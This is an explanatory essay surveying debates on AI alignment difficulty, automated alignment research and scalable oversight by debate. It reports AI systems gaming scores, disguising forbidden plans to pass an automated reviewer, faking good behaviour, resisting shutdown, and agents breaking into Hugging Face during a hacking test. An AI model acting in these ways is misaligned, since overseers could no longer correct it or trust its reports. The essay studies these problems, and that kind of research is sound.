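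Yudkowsky suggested a more practical test in 2021. Redwood Research was training a model to recognise violence in text written by GPT-3, and he hoped the lab could then change the kind of text enough to show what the model had learned instead of "violence". Researchers could run the same kind of experiment on autonomous learning by training an AI to accept shutdown, letting it improve greatly through its own trials in other fields, and checking whether it still accepts shutdown in situations unlike any in its training. If the AI repeatedly stopped accepting shutdown when its abilities spread, and training on more examples couldn't fix this, that would be strong evidence for Soares's claim.

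If acceptance held up through many such rounds, the strong form of claim 2 would look much less likely. The result would count for less if the AI could tell it was being tested, because an AI that was only waiting for a better time to resist would also pass. Researchers would have to examine its reasoning as well as its behaviour, and Christiano wanted a reporter for this purpose.

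## Can AI be trained to do alignment research without becoming dangerous first?

Moderates such as Christiano expect AIs to do much of the work of aligning stronger AIs. Soares, like Yudkowsky, thinks an AI able to do this would already be dangerous. In late 2022, he and Karnofsky tried to find out why they disagreed about this.

Karnofsky showed Soares drafts of his essays on AI risk, and Soares told him that they left out one of the main difficulties of alignment. They argued about it on Slack. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (Karnofsky, 2023) summarises the argument, and both men revised the summary until they were reasonably happy with it. Soares broadly endorsed the passages that describe his views, so it is easier to quote fairly than the raw logs of 2021.

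### What they agreed on

Karnofsky and Soares agreed that an AI is dangerous if it has enough power to defeat people, pursues "convergent instrumental subgoals", and doesn't reliably avoid actions that are obviously unintended and dangerous, such as releasing a bioweapon. These subgoals, such as gaining resources, keeping options open and not being switched off, help with almost any final goal. Karnofsky set a low bar for avoiding dangerous actions, which didn't require the AI to share human values or accept shutdown in every bizarre situation. But he couldn't state the bar as a simple rule, since making a poisonous chemical may be fine in one situation and terrible in another.

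They also agreed that training would go badly if developers pushed AIs to do ever more creative things that people can't do and rewarded them mostly for results. The AIs would learn to pursue instrumental subgoals. They would probably also learn to avoid only the dangerous actions that their overseers can catch and punish, which would not protect anyone once an AI could act without being caught.

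Karnofsky thought developers might have safer ways to train an AI that could still make real discoveries in alignment. Soares saw a deep tension between training an AI safely and getting it to make such discoveries. He said most people weren't seriously trying to resolve that tension, though he didn't claim that nobody could.

### Learning to imitate Alice

To test this, Karnofsky proposed a hypothetical training process that he thought was well towards the safe end. Developers train a model like GPT-3, but with about a thousand times as many parameters, to predict text. He and Soares assumed that this would give it enough raw ability to solve alignment mostly by itself. The developers then use about ten episodes of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make it act exactly like one particular alignment researcher. They don't train it to surpass her, but it must still do what she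 would do on questions unlike any in its training.

Karnofsky said that if this process had at least a 20% chance of producing a safe and powerful AI, people might get lucky with the first such systems, and extra effort could improve the odds. If the chance was 10% or less, they would need a breakthrough, for example in interpretability or training methods.

Both men thought that a perfect copy of a decent researcher would be safe. They disagreed about an imperfect copy, particularly about which of the researcher's traits it would learn first.

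Suppose the researcher is Alice, who studies what individual neurons in a network do. Early in training, the AI picks up simple patterns, such as that Alice's favourite colour is blue or that she examines another neuron after finishing one. Eventually these patterns stop improving its predictions, and it has to know what she does when she has decoded every neuron and must work out how they fit together. Soares thought the AI would then either learn the habits Alice relies on, such as asking what she is trying to achieve, seeking a more general understanding and removing obstacles, or produce something only superficially like her work, such as decoding the first neuron again. In the second case, the AI would be safe but no use for alignment research.

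A commenter with research experience gave a concrete example of the habit. After weeks of trying to prove a mathematical claim, the commenter became convinced it was false, and then had to ask why it had seemed worth proving and how else to get the same benefit. Researchers do this routinely when nobody knows the right path in advance. But suppose developers ask an AI to work out how to make AIs corrigible, and it discovers that corrigibility as they defined it is impossible. If it asks why it wanted corrigibility and how else to get what it wants, it will look for loopholes. It is most likely to find them where its own aims differ from the ones its developers intended, and so conflict with its instructions.

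Soares also had to explain why the AI wouldn't learn Alice's decency as easily. He argued that human writing is full of people planning, learning and getting around obstacles, so an AI that doesn't understand these things makes many wrong predictions and training corrects it. An AI that misunderstands why Alice is decent makes far fewer mistakes. Alice doesn't murder strangers to fund her research, but neither would an Alice who secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, because murder would be a bad way to achieve that. So an AI with the wrong theory of Alice could predict her very well. Once the AI was doing new research, its failures would correct its planning but not its values, as in Soares's sharp left turn. Soares was about 85% confident in this argument.

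### Karnofsky's doubts

Karnofsky doubted both halves of the argument. He thought a realistic amount of training might be enough to teach an AI to avoid egregiously bad actions, even in unfamiliar situations. He also thought alignment research might need much less reflection than Soares believed. In his view, an AI could be "dumb in many ways", never reconsider its goals, and still do alignment research at any level of quality.

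He suspected this second doubt was the more important crux. If good research required an AI to reflect until it reached very strange situations, he would find it much less plausible that its good behaviour would survive.

Soares said his confidence came from playing an imaginary game against himself. One player describes a way the trained AI might go wrong after release, and the other names an example in the training data that would have corrected the mistake. The first player then suggests a subtler mistake, and so on. Karnofsky would win if the only mistakes left required the AI to have learned unnatural concepts, or if they would happen so late that a pivotal act could come first. Soares would win if preventing the remaining mistakes took exotic and unlikely training data. He admitted that the game was "all made-up bullshit" and that players would struggle to agree on whose move was more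 far-fetched.

Several readers wished that Karnofsky and Soares had played some rounds of the game. That would have been useful, because someone who plays both sides and judges the result will rarely be surprised by it. Karnofsky thought someone who worked through the details might reasonably become about 70% confident, but he didn't trust Soares to have thought about it as well as Soares believed. He also relied on machine-learning researchers, including Christiano, who he thought understood Soares's intuition and rejected it, though he said he wouldn't be very surprised to learn that they had misunderstood it.

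### What research consists of

The commenter who described the habit of asking why gave the argument much less weight than Soares did, because the two disagreed about which part of research is slowest. According to the commenter, Soares thinks it is noticing that one's ideas are wrong and letting them go. The commenter thought a competent researcher could replace a wrong idea fairly quickly, and that the slowest part was finding useful ideas among an enormous number of possibilities. If the commenter is right, an AI could speed up research a great deal by searching, while people did most of the rethinking.

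Another commenter proposed a similar division of labour. An AI would apply existing interpretability methods on a huge scale, people would draw new insights from the results, and the process would repeat. The AI would never have to do the work that takes it far from its training. This seems to me the most promising reply to Soares, but research could go no faster than people can come up with new ideas.

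A later reviewer, writing after OpenAI had released its reasoning models o1 and o3, thought Karnofsky's hopes depended on the AI imitating human researchers badly. An AI that copies a researcher may never build world-conquering nanomachines simply because no such situation appears in its training data. A good enough copy would build them whenever the real researcher would think it right, and might misjudge the situation. The reviewer worried that an imitation good enough to be useful would also be dangerous. The success of o1 and o3 also made Karnofsky's ten episodes of reinforcement learning look like very little.

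Karnofsky thought that a human researcher sped up a hundredfold would be safe, but a commenter pointed out that a person who reflected for that long might also end up with crazy values. Karnofsky replied that people's values will change over future generations too, and that he expected a misaligned AI's values to diverge much more.

### What would change their minds

In his summary, Karnofsky proposes a result that should change Soares's mind. AIs trained by roughly the methods of 2023 would have to do really useful alignment research while people were still alive, and while the AIs still seemed silly in important ways or showed no sign of reflecting on their goals. Karnofsky listed more than a dozen papers and posts that showed serious work on the problem, and the research would have to reach the 20th percentile of that list, with an AI as the top contributor. It would also have to show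 that the AI could push past the current frontier, and couldn't depend on some trick.

Karnofsky said he would move towards Soares's view if such work was noticeably missing when AIs were often lead authors of results as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature*.

Soares was less hopeful of a clear signal, because people had often been excited about alignment research that he considered obviously hopeless. Karnofsky thought he and Soares might read the same AI-written papers and each feel vindicated. Karnofsky couldn't think of a comparable test of whether AIs will avoid dangerous actions, since Soares expects them to fail at this only in exotic situations.

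The discussion changed Karnofsky's views somewhat. He now saw a plausible way alignment could be very hard even with harmless-looking training, and found it more reasonable than the mathematical arguments about consistent preferences he had heard before. He wasn't sure his estimate of the risk had changed. Soares said most of his pessimism came from there being many separate ways to fail, and that this was only one of them.

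### Christiano and Alfour on feedback

On 11 December 2022, Christiano had a Slack discussion with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, which was holding a series of such talks with others in the field. Alfour was pessimistic because companies were racing to build AGI, alignment was hard in ways that people handle badly, and there was little time to improve.

Christiano expected alignment to get between 5% and 50% of total investment, depending on how severe the risk looked. Alfour expected 1% to 5%, but he cared more about whether the money would buy useful research, since he thought funders couldn't tell good alignment work from bad, or from spending meant to save face after a small accident. Christiano predicted that Alfour would look at future spending and say "that's not real alignment". A published figure would therefore settle the disagreement only if they first agreed on what to count.

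Christiano and Alfour disagreed less about how long concern over the risk would delay AI. Christiano thought the delay would be three to six months if the danger looked significant but subtle, and one to two years in his median scenario for a bad outcome. Alfour agreed, and attributed much of the delay to the leading companies being worried.

They disagreed more sharply about whether researchers can find out if their methods work before it matters. Christiano thought researchers could almost certainly do laboratory studies of reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score by cheating. If AIs do come to fake good behaviour to pursue hidden aims, he thought there was a better than even chance that researchers could study that too. Most approaches also have parts that researchers can test on weaker AIs. For example, researchers who plan to rely on understanding a model's internals can check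 whether they understand today's models.

Alfour compared alignment to psychology, sociology and philosophy, where people struggle to break abstract ideas into pieces they can measure. He expected AIs to change qualitatively once they interacted extensively with the real world. For instance, an AI might start keeping information in notes on the internet, where tools that inspect its neural network would miss it.

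Christiano asked why AIs would change how they store information at about the same time as catastrophe. He argued that if such changes happen often, researchers can study many examples, and if one happens only once, Alfour should be able to say when and why. Alfour replied that the change only had to come too late for people to study it properly.

He then described a scenario in which people and a supervising AI can judge plans that run for a day. The AI that makes the plans learns to plan years ahead, and its supervisors approve a plan that ruins them. Christiano said the "magic" was in the step where the planner gains this ability. He asked how it learned to plan years ahead without trying any such plans, because a supervisor trained on the same data could presumably learn the same way. Alfour suggested that the planner would discover new methods by acting in the world, but Christiano thought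 the supervisor would see the results of those experiments too.

By the end they had found a crux. Alfour feared that even a well-aligned AI would become part of a larger, unaligned system that included its notes and tools. Christiano agreed that the methods he favoured wouldn't help much with that. He thought AIs could deal with the problem by the time it became severe, just as people who lived before writing was invented could reasonably have left its effects on human values to their descendants. Alfour expected the problem to become severe very quickly. Christiano replied that AIs would also get faster at solving it, so speed alone didn't favour either side, and they ran out of time there.

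### Automated alignment researchers

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether current AIs could do one kind of alignment work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the job of fixing ten known kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The target models were small, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

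Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier methods, wrote a short paper proposing a new one, and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the result, and the agents shared their scores and code before trying again.

The score measures how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect one the training closes across three to five tests. The researchers used a geometric mean so that an agent couldn't score well while neglecting one of the tests. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third would score 40%, while an ordinary average would give 57%. The best methods' scores ranged from 26% for flattery to 96% for reward hacking. For all ten problems, they also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to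 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic announced that its automated researchers had closed 85% of the gap on deception, while people had closed 20%. These figures overstate the agents' advantage because people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The paper acknowledges both problems and doesn't treat the comparison as direct.

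In the experiment most relevant to these debates, Claude Sonnet 5 was used to train an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for Anthropic's full training. This is a small version of what Christiano hoped for, in which one AI helps align the next. But the tests covered only ten known failures, and the early version of Opus 4.8 had already received some alignment-related training.

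These results show that AIs can do useful alignment work without disaster when people choose the problem and a computer can score the answer. Chen and colleagues narrowed their claim in a revised version, titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The agents mostly improved on published methods, and for flattery 98% of their proposals used the same basic approach. Each attempt also began in a fresh session, with a file of notes about earlier ones, so the agents had little opportunity for the long reflection that worries Soares. Soares had already granted that a shallow imitator could analyse a thousand neurons the way people had analysed ten.

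*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, comes somewhat closer to Karnofsky's bar. Its agents outperformed human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. But people chose the problem and the measure of success. The agents Kirgis and colleagues tested had to decide more for themselves and did much worse.

The agents' cheating also matters because both men thought that training for results teaches AIs to avoid only what their overseers would catch. Monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In eight, an agent disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of the flagged attempts became a method the paper reports. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying very hard to escape detection, and that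 a more determined one could tamper with the scoring.

The study supports Christiano against Alfour on one point, because it shows that researchers can get quick, repeatable feedback on alignment failures they already understand. Other parts support Alfour. Agents that improved their score on only one test didn't produce a method that worked elsewhere. The researchers expect harder failures to appear only in tasks lasting days, which would make feedback slower for alignment than for AI abilities. They also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further reinforcement learning, which is close to what Soares doubts.

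In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues defend a position much like Alfour's. Irving, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2026 debate, co-wrote the paper. The paper points out that physicists believed light travelled through an invisible "ether" until experiments corrected them. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a mistake, because a wrong assessment might lead a company to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone finds the error. The paper argues that this could happen even if the AIs doing the research weren't trying to deceive anyone, because people are bad at judging some of the work.

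### OpenAI's research intern and its pauses

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the agents' output. The "automated research intern" that OpenAI announced therefore fits Karnofsky's picture of a useful AI that doesn't reflect much, but people still do the part of research that Soares thinks is dangerous to automate. The announcement can't show which of them is right about an AI that takes over that part.

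OpenAI hopes an automated AI researcher can also do alignment research. It says it doesn't yet know how to get safely to AIs that fully improve themselves, and can't assume alignment will keep pace. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily at about the same time.

Events at OpenAI have also provided an early test of the forecasts about delay. In July 2026, according to METR, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August it placed new restrictions on GPT-6 Astra because of the model's possible hacking abilities. The computing power assigned to Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell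 by 59% the following week, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

Christiano had expected companies to respond to alarming behaviour, and OpenAI did. Its two-week pause was far shorter than the three to six months he forecast, but his forecast was for the total delay before AI became dangerous, and more delay may follow. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models and would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

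## Can people check the work of AIs more capable than themselves?

If AIs come to do most alignment research, people will have to decide which of the AIs' results to rely on. In his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's list, Christiano argued that people could judge an AI's contributions to alignment even if they couldn't have made them. He thought Yudkowsky's denial of this was probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because in almost any practical research, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it.

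Yudkowsky wrote that no AI output could both save the world and be simple enough for people to check before they used it. He also wrote that the alignment field wasn't making real progress and couldn't recognise progress if it happened, so another billion dollars would buy mostly noise. If he is right, AIs that write more papers, and more persuasive ones, would make matters worse.

The exchanges give some support to his view of the field. Soares considers a lot of alignment work that excites other researchers obviously hopeless, so either many competent people or one of the field's most careful critics has misjudged it. But people can disagree about which research will matter in the end and still agree about a particular mistake. Christiano thought existing alignment proposals all fail for reasons that researchers can already describe, so in his view the field can reject bad ideas.

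### A proof and a training method

Mathematics is the field that best supports Christiano's view. According to a comment in *anaguma's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that OpenAI researchers had told him about a proof by an internal model. The proof concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and would settle a Millennium Prize problem if correct. Buckmaster and a collaborator had already released proofs of related results that had been verified in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. People can use Lean to check such proofs even if they could never have found them, and a cleverer AI is no better at getting an invalid proof accepted.

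Lean can't check whether a theorem means what people wanted it to mean. This matters little for a famous problem, since mathematicians agreed on the wording long ago. But when Resolution, Irving's organisation, announced its plans, it said that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Alignment has no agreed formal definition of an AI that does what its developers intend, so Lean has nothing comparable to check.

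A proposed training method is much harder to judge. Suppose an AI suggests 1,000 ways to make models accept correction. Ten would work at any level of ability, 900 would fail in tests on present models, and 90 would pass those tests but fail once a model was strong enough to resist. Testing removes the 900, which raises the share of good methods from 1% to 10%. Repeating the same tests raises it no further, because the remaining methods all pass. Christiano is right that testing takes much less work than inventing the methods, but a company that picked one of the remaining 100 at random would still have a 90% chance of choosing a bad one.

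The share of good methods may fall if the AI learns from the test results, because a bad method that passes earns the same reward as a good one. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) describes a similar problem in ordinary training. He says present methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them, and that when developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He doesn't think the available fixes are reliable yet.

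The difficulty of checking work also depends on who produced it. Writing a harmless thousand-line program is easy, but showing that a thousand lines by a skilled saboteur contain no hidden trick is very hard. The experience from other fields that Christiano cites is therefore good evidence about AIs that are trying to help, but weaker evidence about AIs that want their proposals accepted for some other reason.

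Moderates can answer that researchers should look for better tests. Transformer's March 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved* describes work on "model organisms", in which researchers deliberately try to make a model misaligned and then see how well different methods deal with it. Such tests would expose some of the 90 bad methods, provided that the deliberate flaw resembles the one that would appear in a much stronger AI.

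Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left an AI-safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, goes further in the same article. He argues that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, because models are too expensive, and improve too slowly and smoothly, for any new one to gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, people could survive the failures of the bad methods. In his view, people can check models after release, which Yudkowsky's argument about the first critical try rules out.

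### Two AIs and a judge

Moderates don't claim that people can supervise a superintelligence unaided. In 2023 Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who then led OpenAI's superintelligence alignment team, wrote that people won't be able to reliably supervise AIs much smarter than themselves. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (April 2026) reports that Leike, now at Anthropic, considers this "much easier" than aligning a superintelligence directly. But he wants a model that people would trust with the research more than they trust themselves, and they would need a way to check whether it deserved that trust.

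Scalable oversight refers to methods that use AI to help people judge AI work they could not judge alone. *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experiments. A person who doesn't understand the science can't give the AI useful feedback on the report, so they need help from another AI and a reason to trust that help.

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, proposed a method called debate, in which two AIs argue with each other. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* develops a version from their paper in which a human judge chooses between two answers to a question. Each AI defends one answer and attacks the other's case, and training rewards whichever AI the judge believes. The designers hope that lies will be harder to defend than truths, so that the AIs learn that honest answers win.

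Suppose one AI defends a false conclusion with an argument of a million steps, an honest AI disputes it, and the judge has time to check only one step. The honest AI splits the argument into ten parts and points to the part that contains the mistake. Its opponent must defend that part or concede. They repeat this with the chosen part, and after six rounds a single step remains. The judge can reach the right verdict by checking that step alone.

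The 2018 paper made this precise for an idealised case. A judge with limited computing time who hears from one AI can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. A judge who hears two perfect debaters can settle problems in PSPACE, a class most computer scientists believe is much larger. The paper also tested a simple version with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each picture, and its accuracy rose from 59% to 89% when two AIs took turns choosing the pixels.

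Khan and colleagues ran a more realistic test in 2024, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Language models debated questions about a text that the judge couldn't read. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% without the debate, and weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges got better at finding the truth. This supports the moderates' hope, but in both experiments the debaters' main advantage was information that the judge lacked. A superintelligence would also reason better than its judge, which is the situation that worries Yudkowsky.

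### Mistakes that neither debater can find

Barnes, who also appears in the 2021 logs, found the most important known weakness of debate after Irving hired her to work on it at OpenAI. In her experiments, which Irving described to 80,000 Hours in June 2026, people argued about the answers to physics problems before a human judge who hadn't seen the context. Over several quick rounds, Barnes found ways for the dishonest side to win and changed the rules to stop them, until she found one she couldn't stop.

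The dishonest debater gave a complicated argument that sounded right but reached a false conclusion, and neither debater knew where the mistake was. The honest debater could say only that there was probably a flaw somewhere, and the dishonest one could reply that an opponent who really knew of a flaw would point to it. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. In the million-step example, the honest AI wins only if it can tell which of the ten parts is wrong. If it knows only that the conclusion is false, it has to guess, and almost any step it picks will be sound.

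More capable AIs might find more of the flaws, but they would also build more complicated arguments. Irving said that even a superintelligence would not be "infinitely strong", so it may find the evidence for a claim but miss the counterevidence that should win. He said researchers had no good solution to this problem. Newer versions of debate have mathematical guarantees, but these depend on assumptions, including that the AI making an argument can correctly answer questions about its parts.

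Current models also can't keep up a long debate. According to Irving, their accuracy decays and the exchange falls apart after a couple of turns, while people can argue for hours and make dozens or hundreds of points. He took this as a sign that experiments aren't yet testing the conditions that matter. In the example, two rounds would narrow a million steps to 10,000, still far more than the judge can read. Experiments with today's models may therefore be too short or simple for obfuscated arguments to appear.

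Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues (2025), including Irving, argued in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that debate would solve "outer alignment", meaning that training rewards what the developers really want, if researchers also had a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and guarantees that the AI explores enough possible behaviour during training. An AI can still learn a different aim from the one its training rewards. For that problem they relied on continued training, which they thought would work well enough where the stakes are low. Debate would thus help most while mistakes can still be corrected, whereas Yudkowsky is concerned with the moment when they no longer can be.

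### The Yudkowsky–Irving debate

Yudkowsky and Irving debated these questions at ILIAD III in August 2026.

They opened with a survey in which they showed disagreement by how high they raised a hand. His first statement was that he expected superalignment, the task of aligning a superintelligence, to be beyond the reach of current human institutions "or their close neighbors". Irving raised his hand, then corrected its height to show strong disagreement. According to gustaf, who published the transcript on 14 November, they next discussed how Resolution's work is meant to make a difference, and then examined scalable oversight in depth.

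The two disagree less about the danger than Irving's raised hand suggests. In his June interview, he called the argument that AIs will seek power as a means to other goals "basically the right story". He thought people should already have started slowing AI development, and should do so now. Reed reports that Irving thinks full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years.

He also described the companies' plans as training a model to have a good character, using AIs to help supervise other AIs, and watching for bad behaviour. He thought these plans might work, but that nobody had a strong argument that they would. Some of the companies' own researchers have said much the same. Singh, in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*, quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who wrote in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment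 for superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one.

Irving expects a qualitative change when AIs pass human ability. Until then, people can mostly understand what a model does and correct it. Afterwards, models will increasingly supervise one another, and all of people's observations will come from before the change. He points out that today's training methods might work if a perfectly aligned superintelligence could go back in time and supervise its weaker predecessors, but the weaker models have to be built first.

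Irving had argued about this with Amodei at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought that a model trained on good behaviour would go on behaving well as it grew. Irving was less confident, and his later work on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, added to his doubts. Its trainers had taught it fairly well to avoid racist statements when it answered factual questions, but when they also taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Reed objected that more capable models would surely carry such a lesson over. Irving agreed that models probably generalise better as they improve, but thought people depend on this too much. Sparrow is a small example of how passing a check on one kind of task can be little evidence of how a model will behave on another.

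### Resolution's plan

Irving proposes looking for reasons to trust a method before anyone uses it to build a superintelligence. Resolution grew out of the alignment team at Britain's AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a group that uses mathematics to study how neural networks learn. It aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, with AIs doing much of the work, and to pursue many ideas at once because it knows of none that is highly likely to succeed alone.

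Irving said in the interview that the purpose of this research was to "buy the future". Companies do so by experimenting on their strongest models, but those aren't superintelligent. Researchers can also design small experiments that reproduce an obstacle they expect later, or write down a mathematical model of a superintelligent AI and ask whether an oversight method would work on it. Irving said that nobody could currently prove, even in a toy setting like this, that scalable oversight works reliably as AIs grow stronger.

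Resolution hopes to prove that methods such as debate make unsafe behaviour tolerably rare, given enough training and certain assumptions. It doesn't aim to prove this for real neural networks, but to bring actual training as close as possible to the conditions in the theorems. Even if a debate has a safe outcome in theory, with both AIs arguing honestly, practical training might never reach it. With a theorem, researchers would know which assumptions to test, which is better than testing behaviour alone. But they wouldn't know whether those assumptions still hold in an AI stronger than any they have tested, so Yudkowsky's question would remain in a narrower form.

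Resolution accepts much of his complaint about the field. Its announcement describes knowing "the difference between apparent progress and real progress" as the key to automated alignment research. Resolution proposes to check results with both theory and experiments, because false progress is less likely to pass both. Like Bowkis and colleagues, it worries about mistakes that are hard to catch. It also isn't confident that automation will work in time.

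Resolution's new agent foundations team, which works on the theory of what agents are, also worries that research on automation might improve AI in general as well and leave people less time, according to *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*. The team expects Resolution to avoid that kind of work, but said that joining did not mean it endorsed everything the organisation does.

Resolution has stayed outside the AI companies partly because it may find only obstacles. It plans to publish those too, and thinks an independent organisation can more easily speak out about them.

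## Does the behaviour of language models count against the pessimists?

The pessimists worked out most of their arguments before anyone could talk to a capable AI. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it usually did what its users meant and gave sensible answers to moral questions. That October Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, published *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, arguing that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger should now consider alignment somewhat easier than they once had. They replied that he had misunderstood which part of alignment they thought was hard.

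### What Barnett claimed

Barnett pointed out that someone may fail to do what you want either because your instructions don't capture it or because the person doesn't want to follow them. He argued that MIRI had expected both problems to be hard to solve for AI, and that GPT-4 was evidence that the first is easier than MIRI had made it sound.

Barnett agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values. His argument was about whether developers could get a function that rates any outcome about as an ordinary person would, since an AI could understand human values perfectly and still lie about them or stay silent. He thought GPT-4 already came close to this, because people can ask it whether an outcome is good and usually get a reasonable answer. In his view, developers might soon be able to use such answers as the goal for another AI. He didn't claim that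 GPT-4 cares about human values, or that anyone knew how to make an AI pursue that goal.

### What the older texts say

Several of MIRI's older texts support Barnett. In a 2007 essay about wishes, Yudkowsky imagined asking a genie to get your mother out of a burning building. If you wish only for her to be far from the centre of the building, the genie may throw her out, because the wish leaves out that you want her alive and unhurt. In *Magical Categories* (2008) he retold a story, whose source he had never found, about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It correctly sorted 50 photos with tanks and 50 without. In the usual telling, it had learned to recognise cloudy weather, because the photos with tanks were all taken on cloudy days.

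Soares wrote in 2016 that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk he used the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called it a "pretty realistic" fictional depiction of AI. He divided the work into designing a process that learns what people value and connecting it correctly to the part of the AI that acts. He described both as critical, so he probably didn't mean that only the second was difficult.

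Other passages support MIRI. Soares's 2016 paper also said that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". MIRI's research agenda illustrated the same point with contraceptives, which people keep using even after they learn why evolution made sex pleasurable.

Bensinger had summed up the idea in the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care". Barnett argued that people now misremember what the slogan meant. In the original essay, the genie follows its programmers' written goal too literally and doesn't care what they meant by it. Barnett was right about the essay, but that genie still understands what its programmers meant, which is the claim MIRI was defending.

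The best evidence for Barnett's view is about timing. In 2010 someone wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky replied "Well said". Barnett guessed that MIRI had expected AIs to understand language only just before AGI, too late for developers to use that ability for alignment. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AIs to reach GPT-4's command of language so early. An AI's understanding of people is no help if it comes only once the AI can overpower them, but GPT-4 understood people fairly well while its developers could still retrain it.

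### Knowing and wanting

Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He had always thought the hard part was shaping what an AI prefers. He said the essay about wishes showed how much detail developers would have to get into an AI's preferences, and that doing this would be unreliable even for one simple fact. He compared GPT-4's moral judgement to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which the machine would need but which shouldn't make anyone more hopeful that it will work. He added that nobody had predicted GPT-4, so MIRI hadn't worded its explanations to prevent this misreading.

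Soares said he could only partly see Barnett's argument. He thought the hard part of specifying values was finding a goal that stays good when a superintelligence pursues it with all its power, and that a person's answers to moral dilemmas don't contain such a goal. Ordinary people, he thought, couldn't supply one directly either, but careful people could do so indirectly, by pointing the AI at whatever people would want if they knew more and thought for longer. He considered this approach probably right and estimated that choosing the goal was less than 20% of the alignment problem. Most of the rest, in his view, was getting an AI to pursue any chosen goal at all.

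Barnett asked Soares to name something people could do that models wouldn't be able to do by 2028. Soares predicted that a model trained only on text from before 1991 would not come up with the indirect approach when asked what superintelligent machines should do. He warned that this would only loosely test the ability he cared about. The test would also be expensive, since someone would have to train a model just for it.

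Bensinger, who had worked on the *Fantasia* material, said that Mickey's broom illustrated a gap in the theory, because nobody could formally describe a powerful optimiser that would do something as simple as fill a bucket and then stop. He said MIRI hoped somebody would find the puzzle annoying enough to solve, and wasn't predicting that real machines would fail to fill buckets, which simple software could already do. A commenter replied that MIRI had claimed people didn't know how to make an *AGI* do everyday tasks safely, and that GPT-4 was roughly an AGI. Bensinger had in mind an AI that plans strategically to achieve its goal, so they disagreed about whether GPT-4 was the kind of system the old examples described.

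He also expected preferences to be harder to instil than knowledge. A false belief makes an AI worse at many tasks, so reality "bites back", in his phrase, whereas a bad preference needn't make it worse at any. The commenter 1a3orn objected that developers decide what training punishes, so they can make it punish bad preferences as much as false beliefs. Bensinger answered that an AI with an unrelated goal could behave well in training because it expected to benefit, and feedback on its behaviour couldn't distinguish it from an AI with the right goal. He added that learning half of good reasoning tends to lead an AI to the rest, but learning half of human values doesn't. 1a3orn disagreed, arguing that feedback becomes more detailed as a model improves. For example, a model that learns never to lie, even to the Nazis, can get feedback on that mistake and then on subtler ones.

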